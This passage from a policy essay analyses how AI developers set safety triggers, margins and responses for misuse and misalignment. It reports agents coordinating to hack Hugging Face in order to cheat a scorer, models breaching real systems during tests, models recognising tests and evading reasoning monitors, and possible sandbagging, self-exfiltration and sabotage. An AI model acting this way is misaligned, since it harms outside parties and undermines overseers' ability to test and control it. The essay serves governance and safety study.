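The slow scenarios offer this advantage only if people hear about the incidents. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for risks from advanced AI in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference. They found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If a company hides its near misses, its competitors can't learn from them, and in a slow misalignment scenario near misses provide most of the warning.

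The harm from acting too early or too late also differs between scenarios. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In slow misuse, a late start does limited damage that the developer can usually correct, whereas a needless restriction hurts legitimate users every year, including those who defend computer networks. In fast misalignment, a late start may be impossible to correct. Fast misalignment therefore probably has a low fault tolerance (the economists' term) for delay, much lower than slow misuse. Nobody has measured either tolerance, but the difference is a reason to set a compromise closer to what fast misalignment requires.

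Qiao and colleagues also want responses to depend on urgency and whether the harm is reversible. They recommend fast containment for frequent harms that spread quickly. For widespread harms that would be hard to reverse, they recommend capability thresholds set in advance, tests before deployment, and ways for people to take over, roll back or shut down a system. This advice is sensible for misuse, but for misalignment a test before deployment can again come too late.

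### Is AI research speeding up?

Most of the 2026 evidence on takeoff speed concerns the first stage of takeoff, when AI begins to automate AI research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work.

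OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimated that in October agents working without help completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79 percent of those checks but failed 75 percent of the time on complex code for running finished models.

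Success on tasks is only loosely related to the pace of research. OpenAI's September report acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep up with these numbers, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. If agents did 80 percent of the work instantly, the other 20 percent would still take as long as before, so research could go at most five times as fast. Agents also still needed a lot of steering from people. Over the six months to July, more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once, and very little of what agents produced was high-level planning.

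METR tried to measure the pace of progress more directly by spending eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

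The estimate varies widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which METR says may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion. Still, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

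Even firm evidence that the pace of AI progress had doubled would not show that takeoff will be fast, because the dispute is largely about whether the acceleration compounds. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, ten years of progress at the old rate would take five years. If it then doubled again after every two years' worth of progress, the first two years' worth would take twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. All ten years' worth would take just over 23 months, with the last eight years' worth taking less than a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Shortages of computing power, slow experiments or tasks that agents can't learn could each stop the compounding.

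Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, sounded less cautious at the end of November. He told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (Morris, 2026, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, "DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves"). His claim and the October finding can both be true if AI's contribution grew during the autumn, or if it replaced human effort without raising the overall pace. The October finding deserves more weight because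 it rests on measurements, while his claim is a remark by an executive whose company is competing for the lead.

Research that requires new ideas still seems hard for agents. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. This early result is based on a single technique, but it covers a whole research project, whereas most of OpenAI's figures cover parts of one.

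Benchmarks give some support to both sides. The best score on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, however, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored above that trend. Better measurement may not settle the matter soon, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

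### What forecasters expect

Eli Lifland and co-authors described a fast takeoff in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and far exceeds human experts by the end of that year. They presented it as a plausible path, and some of them expected events to take longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's estimate several months ahead of that timeline. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which do the same in turn.)

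Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040, but we can infer little from that date about how fast takeoff would be once it began. Even a sceptic's 20 percent is far too high for a company to design its commitments as if a fast takeoff couldn't happen.

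In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on people and organizations, which take time to change how they work. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

If they are right, the speed axis combines how fast capabilities advance with how fast they affect society. Slow institutions would delay many of AI's benefits and some of its harms. They offer less protection against misuse, since a criminal gang can adopt a new model without institutional approval, and least against misalignment inside an AI company, where the models are already in use on the company's own computers.

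The evidence so far fits both fast and slow scenarios. AI does a much larger share of AI research than it did a year ago, and at least one company seems to be progressing faster as a result, but no one has shown that the gains compound. Some people close to the work are worried enough to want a slower pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

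### What misuse has done so far

Misuse has many more known victims than misalignment. Bengio and colleagues report that people use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and nonconsensual sexual images. They consider these harms well documented but find little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Security analyses by AI companies also indicate that criminals and government-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks.

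The evidence on biological weapons is different. Although they had no known attack to respond to, several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

Qiao and colleagues reach a broadly similar view. They count misuse, crime, false information and failures in critical systems among the most pressing current concerns because these have already done harm. They consider catastrophic risks, including loss of control over AI, poorly understood because researchers don't know what conditions would trigger them.

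### What models under test have done

The best-documented case of misalignment is the break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from records that OpenAI provided. On July 8, OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later took part in the attack.

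OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. Some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At the height of the attack, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board quickly joined in.

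Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did this work in six days at OpenAI. They could read over a thousand full transcripts, but they did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's own research infrastructure or check the company's separate report. Their conclusions about the agents' motives rely heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may be incomplete.

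This counts as misalignment even though the agents expressed a mundane motive, which was to pass a test. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they wanted power over people. Whether more capable models would develop larger aims is an open question, but several hundred agents with a narrow aim were enough to break into another company.

Other developers have disclosed similar events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked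 another company during testing* (2026) reports a case at Meta, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that a Google model entered three companies' systems.

Some of these incidents could reasonably be called accidents. A model that truly believed it was in a simulation was doing roughly what its testers had asked, and people made the configuration error. This reading is less convincing for Anthropic's cases, because the company found that its models dismissed contrary evidence. For the design of a commitment, the label matters less than the fact that no malicious customer was involved, so a safeguard aimed at users would not have helped.

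In early 2026, METR examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary by the news site PulseAugur, METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations outside their developers' control, but could not have kept them going against serious security measures. This fits slow misalignment well, because the early cases are weak enough for people to stop and study. However, OpenAI paused some of its training only after the July break-in had done harm.

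Counting incidents won't show which danger is greater. Frequent fraud is weak evidence of how likely a biological attack is, and a break-in during a test is weak evidence of how likely people are to permanently lose control of AI. The economists who weighted models by their average accuracy had the same problem with rare crises. The record does show that both kinds of harm occur, so a developer can't treat either as purely hypothetical.

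### Overlaps and omissions

More than one scenario can come true. A government might steal a model's weights and then run the model with fewer controls than its developer used, so that misuse leads to misalignment. A criminal might use an agent to attack a bank and then be unable to stop it. The Hugging Face agents used the kind of hacking skills that companies test for because they worry about criminals, so a single measurement can sometimes serve as a trigger for both misuse and misalignment.

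The scenarios can also follow one another. Years of slow misuse could end in a fast takeoff, and a company that had spent those years refining its filters for malicious users might have prepared for the wrong danger. Levin and Williams assumed that one model of the economy was right throughout each simulation, but an AI commitment may have to work while the right model of the danger changes.

Speed and the kind of danger are linked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control, because the ways of securing, monitoring and shaping AI systems would matter much more once those systems built their own successors. OpenAI likewise writes that it can't assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities. Someone who became convinced that takeoff would be fast should therefore probably worry more about misalignment too,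 so equal weights on the four scenarios are hard to defend except as a starting point.

At least two serious dangers fall outside the grid. One is a slow loss of human influence, in which people and institutions hand more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. In this scenario, no one intends harm and every system does what its owner asked. Bengio and colleagues put effects on jobs and human autonomy in a separate category of "systemic" risks. The harm builds up across society, and perhaps no test of a single model would reveal it.

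The other is a small group, such as a company's leaders or a few government officials, using AI that obeys them to seize power. This is literally misuse, but it differs from the misuse in the table because the people causing the harm might also decide whether a trigger has fired and how to respond. Better tests and stronger filters would not stop them, and tight security around the model could even help them keep control of it.

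The four AI scenarios share an assumption, just as the four American models all assumed rational expectations. Each scenario assumes that the developer is willing to keep its promise and can measure something about its own model that warns of the harm. With a slow loss of influence, there may be nothing to measure in any one model, and with a seizure of power, the developer may not be willing to keep its promise. A commitment could therefore do well in all four scenarios and still fail in these two cases.

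## Which triggers give enough warning?

A trigger has to fire early enough for the developer to finish its response before serious harm occurs, but not years before anyone needs the protection. A developer can watch for five main kinds of evidence: scores on capability tests, the computing power used in training, the pace of progress, incidents, and its own failure to show that a danger is absent.

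| Trigger | Slow misuse | Fast misuse | Slow misalignment | Fast misalignment | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Good warning | Good only with frequent tests and a wide margin | Shows what a model can do, but not what it tends to do | Weak, since a model may hide its abilities | Delayed release, or filters that hinder honest users |
| Training compute | Rough warning before training starts | Misses gains from better methods | Rough reason to start checking early | Misses gains from better methods | Small if the response is only more testing |
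| Pace of progress | Little | Warns that margins are too thin, perhaps late | Little | Same as for fast misuse, and more valuable | Early spending on security and monitoring |
| Incident | Frequent and informative | May arrive with the disaster | Good if staff look for near misses | May come too late or stay hidden | An investigation and perhaps a short pause |
| Failure to show absence | Works, but often stricter than necessary | Still works when tests become too easy | Well suited | Well suited, if the evidence is trustworthy | High if the response is an indefinite halt |

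These entries are judgments. A developer can combine several kinds of trigger, as Anthropic does. Its policy has thresholds for basic chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in sensitive positions, and automated research. These are from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and was the latest version listed on Anthropic's web page as last updated on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

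The threshold for new weapons covers those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. Anthropic's models meet the research threshold if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably caused a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

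### Capability tests

A capability test gives the most direct warning of misuse because it measures the help that a criminal would get. The developer first has to decide which abilities matter. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, lists six abilities that could justify costly protections:

- advising a nonexpert on how to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
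- helping moderately funded state programs develop far more damaging weapons of these kinds
- making professional persuasion much more effective for the same money
- raising a moderately funded state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws
- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up

He chose abilities that have a plausible path to harm and might appear fairly soon. They also have to carry a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Protecting against them has to be difficult, because a developer can adopt easy protections at once.

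Five of the six triggers mainly concern what people could do with a model. Only automated research bears directly on misalignment, so a developer could adopt the whole list and still have just one trigger to cover two of the four scenarios. Anthropic's thresholds are more balanced, but none of them covers hacking. Karnofsky considered the case for the two hacking triggers weaker than for some of the others, but that was in 2024, before hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

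The choice of abilities also depends on takeoff speed. Karnofsky suggests that fraud, for example, might not qualify, because early cases could lead banks to improve their defenses before the losses became enormous. This is reasonable if takeoff is slow, but in a fast takeoff criminals might get several new generations of models before banks had responded to the first.

After choosing an ability, a developer needs a test hard enough to be informative. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one, the model would coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. As a precedent, he cites the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. If a model passes a limit eval, the developer has no practical way left to show that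 the model lacks the dangerous ability, and he thinks the developer should then act as though the model may have it.

Easier tests stop being useful once models pass them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk from automated research. The models had reached the ceiling on most of the relevant tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the same problem with tests had lowered its confidence that its models were below the threshold, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

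Setting the threshold very low does not reliably solve this problem, because the developer may drop the trigger before it is needed. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not need those safeguards, and it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint for further testing. That decision may well have been correct.

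### Computing power

Before training starts, a developer knows how much computing power it will use, and a model can't hide the amount. Lawmakers like this measure for these reasons. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB-53 covers models above 10²⁶.

But two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they know and how they behave. The measure also gets worse as methods improve. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* therefore uses "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power a developer would have needed to get the same improvement with the old methods. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, while raw computing power triples.

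Suppose that methods become three times as efficient every year, as in that example. After two years, a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing power, and a fixed limit on computing power might miss that model. If efficiency improved five times as fast, the same reduction would take less than five months. Crossing such a limit is therefore a poor reason to stop but a good reason to start testing, since a false alarm would then lead only to unneeded tests.

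### The pace of progress

Faster progress can make a safety margin too thin, though it is not dangerous in itself. Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration uses two baselines: the rate of progress the company would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. For progress to qualify, the company must "observe or expect" double both rates, and still more acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

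AI may already have transformed research by the time overall progress doubles. In the company's example, doubled progress means that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year. If computing power still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that output rises with the square root of each. With no extra computing power, tripling the pace of discovery would take nine times as much work. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, and employees informally report about twelvefold. These figures are weak evidence, but they suggest that a developer could get earlier warning by tracking how much faster its researchers work.

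Benchmark results also arrive after the research that produced them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. In October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. The word "expect" lets the company act on forecasts, as it did in November when it decided that it had met the threshold. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. The company did not disclose in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

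Small choices can also change the result. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. Mowshowitz notes that an estimate of about 1.7 rises to about 1.9 when it includes recent internal models. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* counts the data in four ways and fits eight curves to each.

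A revision in July 2026 made the trigger less sensitive in one respect. If AI made research much faster but a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. This makes sense if the trigger is meant to measure how fast capabilities are growing now, but it makes the trigger a weaker warning, because progress could jump as soon as the shortage ended.

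At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects and detailed monitoring of its own research. A false alarm would therefore mean paying early for measures that would probably be useful later. If the response were a halt, a false alarm would cost far more.

### Incidents

An incident is evidence that a model, or someone using it, has done something harmful, so nobody has to argue about whether a test was realistic. Such evidence helps mainly in the slow scenarios, because in the fast ones the first clear incident may be the disaster that the commitment was supposed to prevent. Criminals also rarely reveal which model they used, so a developer may not learn that its model was involved.

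None of Anthropic's four thresholds depends on an incident. That is a gap, because incident triggers demand little of a developer. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI, and investigating a false alarm need not take longer. To get the most warning, a developer should count near misses as incidents, so that an agent that gets around a control sets off the response even if it does no damage.

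### Failure to show that a danger is absent

A developer can also reverse the burden of proof by acting unless it can show that a model is safe enough. Anthropic moved toward this in October 2024, when it stopped relying on fixed tests and began requiring a positive argument that each model was far enough below the thresholds.

By early 2026 that argument had become hard to make for automated research. Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than an earlier one. Publishing the report was a good way to handle the uncertainty because the report was useful even if the model was below the threshold.

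For misalignment, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. At first the argument can be that the models are not capable enough. Later it will probably need evidence from monitoring, restrictions on what the models can access, and signs that they do not tend to deceive people. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

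This kind of trigger still works when tests become too easy, which makes it valuable in both fast scenarios. But it will produce many false alarms, because a highly capable model that is harmless may be just as hard to prove safe as a dangerous one. If the promised response is a complete halt, the developer will be under great pressure to accept a weak argument. It is better to begin with a response that would do the developer little harm if carried out by mistake, such as closer monitoring.

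### How wide should the safety margin be?

However good a trigger is, capabilities keep growing between tests and while the developer prepares its response. The safety margin has to cover that growth:

margin = rate of progress × (time between tests + time to put the response in place) + measurement error

The best scores on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen by about 14 points a year. If a developer tests every three months and needs six months to respond, the trigger needs a margin of 14 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 10.5 points, leaving out measurement error. If scores rose five times as fast, or 70 points a year, the margin would be 52.5 points.

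Testing after a set amount of progress instead of on set dates helps. If the developer tests after every gain of 3.5 points, the margin at the fast pace is 3.5 + 70 × 0.5 = 38.5 points. Preparing the response in advance helps much more. If the response takes one month instead of six, the margin falls to 3.5 + 70 ÷ 12, or about 9.3 points.

| Design | Margin at 14 points a year | Margin at 70 points a year | How early the larger margin acts if progress is slow |
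|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 3 months, respond in 6 months | 10.5 | 52.5 | 3.75 years |
| Test every 3.5 points, respond in 6 months | 10.5 | 38.5 | 2.75 years |
| Test every 3.5 points, respond in 1 month | 4.7 | 9.3 | 8 months |

The last column shows how early a developer would act if it planned for a fast takeoff that did not come. With a margin of 52.5 points, it would impose its safeguards 3.75 years before the model became dangerous, although nine months would have been enough. With the prepared response, it would act only eight months early. Preparation therefore makes compromise easier, because the same margin is wide enough in the fast scenarios and does little harm in the slow ones. Someone has to build and maintain safeguards that may sit unused, but this will often be less of a burden than years of restrictions.

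Frequent testing has limits too. At the fast pace, 3.5 points would take about 18 days. Anthropic used to test every three months and once finished three days late. It moved to every six months because, it says, rushed tests draw out less of what a model can do. A developer that wants results every 18 days would have to rely on quick automated tests and keep the harder ones for models near the threshold.

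The current policy partly adjusts to the pace of progress. It calls for a risk report every three to six months, but requires a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. If the company finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, the analysis is due within 30 days, in which time progress at 70 points a year would add almost six points.

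Anthropic also once promised a sixfold buffer in effective compute. At the ninefold annual growth in its example, this buffer would last about ten months, and at five times that pace, about two. The company dropped the number in 2024 after finding that its methods could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. This uncertainty is a serious problem for any such calculation, because an error of five points adds five points to every margin in the table, and nobody knows whether the actual error is five points.

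The index is only a stand-in for dangerous capability. It combines general benchmarks, and no one has established which score corresponds to being able to coach a novice through making a weapon. Its growth rate can also change. It roughly doubled in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. A dangerous ability could also appear suddenly while the index rises smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies as a limitation of its misalignment analysis. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for choosing an exact threshold.

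### Acting on changes when the level is unknown

Central banks have a similar problem with the "natural" rates in their rules. The natural rate of unemployment is the one that keeps inflation steady, and the natural rate of interest neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. No one can observe either, and economists' estimates can be badly wrong. A bank that thinks unemployment is too high when it is at its natural rate will keep interest rates too low and cause inflation.

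Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams studied this in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (2002). They favored rules that raise or lower the interest rate from its existing level, in response to inflation and to changes in economic activity:

i = i₋₁ + a·(π − π*) − b·(u − u₋₁)

Here π* is the bank's inflation target, u is unemployment, u₋₁ is unemployment in the previous quarter, and a and b are positive numbers. The natural rate of unemployment, u*, does not appear because it cancels out if it is the same in both quarters: (u − u*) − (u₋₁ − u*) = u − u₋₁. They also found that underestimating the errors in estimates of natural rates does significantly more harm than overestimating them.

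The level at which an AI model becomes dangerous is likewise unknown. A developer can't measure how far a model is from that level, but it can measure how far the model has advanced since the last test. It can therefore test after every 3.5 points without knowing where the danger begins. Given the finding about errors, a developer that is unsure how accurate its tests are should probably assume they are worse than they look.

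The comparison with central banks fails when the developer has to decide whether to stop. If progress continues at exactly 14 points a year, a trigger that responds only to faster progress will never fire, even as the model passes the dangerous level. A central bank avoids this kind of drift because its rule also responds to inflation, which it can measure every quarter and compare with a target. The closest equivalent for AI is a steady supply of small incidents, which the slow scenarios provide but the fast ones may not. A developer can therefore use changes to decide when to test again, but it needs at least a rough estimate of the dangerous level to know when to act.

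A second reason for caution is that a rule robust to one kind of ignorance can be fragile to another. Orphanides and Williams tested their rules, which set ρ equal to one, in a forward-looking model. Rules with ρ equal to one typically made Rudebusch and Svensson's backward-looking model unstable.

### Models that recognize tests

The margin formula uses a fixed number for measurement error. That is reasonable if the error is random noise, but not if a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

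Several system cards, the reports that companies publish on their tests of new models, describe this problem. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, outside testers at Apollo Research found no severe misalignment in preliminary tests, but they thought the results provided little evidence either way because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. The model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

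A model may recognize a test simply by noticing, as a person might, that the scenario is artificial, so recognition alone does not show that the model has something to hide. But in an experiment described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test. This gives some reason for concern, because at least part of the model's good behavior may have depended on that recognition.

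In the misuse scenarios, tests usually go wrong because testers fail to draw out an ability the model has. Testers can reduce this error by trying as hard as a criminal would, or by retraining a copy of the model so that it doesn't refuse. A model could also deliberately underperform on a weapons test, but a criminal's intentions don't make that more likely.

In the misalignment scenarios, the measurement error depends on how dangerous the model is. A model that wants to conceal its aims has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks it is being watched, and a more capable model will be better at recognizing when it is. The most dangerous models could therefore look safest in tests. Suppose a developer considers a score of 170 dangerous and sets its trigger at 150, leaving a margin of 20 points. A random error of five points would use up a quarter of that margin. But if a model never scores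 above 145 when it recognizes a test, the trigger will not fire, even if the developer lowers it to 146.

Running more tests doesn't solve this either. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent tests, a standard statistical rule puts its rate of misbehavior below about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With 30,000 clean tests, the limit falls to 0.01 percent. This holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the model's behavior. If the model can tell tests from real work, the limit applies only to how it behaves in tests.

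Models can also mistake real systems for part of a simulation, as they did in Anthropic's security incidents. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss bad behavior in a test just because the model knew the test wasn't real, since the model may wrongly conclude the same about a real situation.

For misalignment, developers need some triggers that don't depend on how a model behaves in tests. They can monitor its ordinary work, though the model may suspect monitoring there too. They can also base triggers on how much access a model has and how heavily people rely on it, as Anthropic's misalignment threshold partly does. A developer can check its own records to see which models can change training code, approve their own work or access their successors' weights. It can also require a new safety argument before granting any of these powers, so the check comes before the model has the opportunity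 to do harm.

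## Which responses reduce risk in more than one scenario?

Most responses block one route to harm, so a response that works well in one scenario may do almost nothing in another. Two responses help in all four scenarios: protecting a model's weights from theft, and isolating and monitoring models inside the company. But both take months or longer to build well, and a fast takeoff may not allow enough time.

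Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their current safeguards. For each of its thresholds, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to use alongside more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into the stages of research, internal use and public release. The model and its safeguards both undergo a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safeguards for AI in development"). Anthropic's policy gives no costs or timetable for its safeguards, and OpenAI has published figures for only some of its own, so many of the costs and times given here are judgments.

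### Protecting model weights

Security against theft helps in both misuse scenarios, because a thief can run a stolen model without filters or monitoring. It helps most in the fast scenario, where a stolen model could be much stronger than anything defenders had prepared for. It also helps against misalignment, because the same barriers make it harder for a model to send out a copy of itself. METR counts this kind of self-copying among the dangers of using powerful models internally.

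These barriers don't stop a model from causing harm from inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. This was part of Anthropic's reason for deciding in May 2025 that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Its threat models for automated research generally involved sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require stealing the model's weights. It also argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded help with weapons through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through stolen weights.

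Anthropic recommends stronger security for greater dangers. For help with basic chemical and biological weapons, it suggests precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over outside applications and software updates. For new kinds of weapons and for automated research, it recommends roughly level four security on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organization. At that level, even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen model weights.

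A developer might finish the simpler precautions in weeks or months, but the stronger standard could easily take a year or more. It also slows research, because staff can no longer copy models or install tools freely. Since this work is useful in every scenario and hard to speed up, a developer should start it long before a trigger fires.

### Filtering requests and limiting access

Filters check what users ask and what the model answers, and block anything that looks like dangerous help. They work well against slow misuse, because the developer can fix them as people find ways around them. They also help against fast misuse, but one jailbreak that spreads online could give thousands of people a far more capable assistant before the developer fixes the filter. Filters also block some honest users, such as biologists who study dangerous viruses, so Anthropic exempts trusted users.

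A filter usually checks one conversation at a time, so a criminal can evade it by dividing a project among several accounts. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also investigates afterwards, using AI agents and human reviewers to collect evidence across accounts. These investigations may stop a project that needs hundreds of harmful answers, though they won't prevent the first one.

Filters on public use do not cover a company's internal use of its models. OpenAI has partly closed this gap by giving its internal models the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that its customers face. These filters could stop a malicious employee, and perhaps an agent that tries to break into another system. They are unlikely to stop a model that quietly weakens a safety test, because that work looks like ordinary programming.

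A developer can also restrict who may use a model. OpenAI offers strong abilities to vetted experts through two programs, Daybreak for defending computer networks and Rosalind for the life sciences. In cybersecurity, OpenAI wants to use what it calls a "defender's window", a period when advances in AI give defenders an advantage that may not last. Defenders can then find and repair flaws before criminals have equally good tools. A company can restrict access within days, but building a fair vetting process may take months, and the company loses sales in the meantime.

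Keeping a strong model private can make misalignment more dangerous, because the company still wants to benefit from the model and may rely on it more heavily for its own research. Internal use at OpenAI can give a model access to the internet, staff messages, source code and the company's infrastructure, and OpenAI regards this step as a major change in risk. Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends partly on this kind of reliance and access, so withholding a model from the public could push the company toward that threshold. A commitment that limits public access should therefore limit internal access too.

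METR objects that private development, in which a company announces its models only at release, exposes people to danger without their knowledge or consent.

### Isolating and monitoring models inside the company

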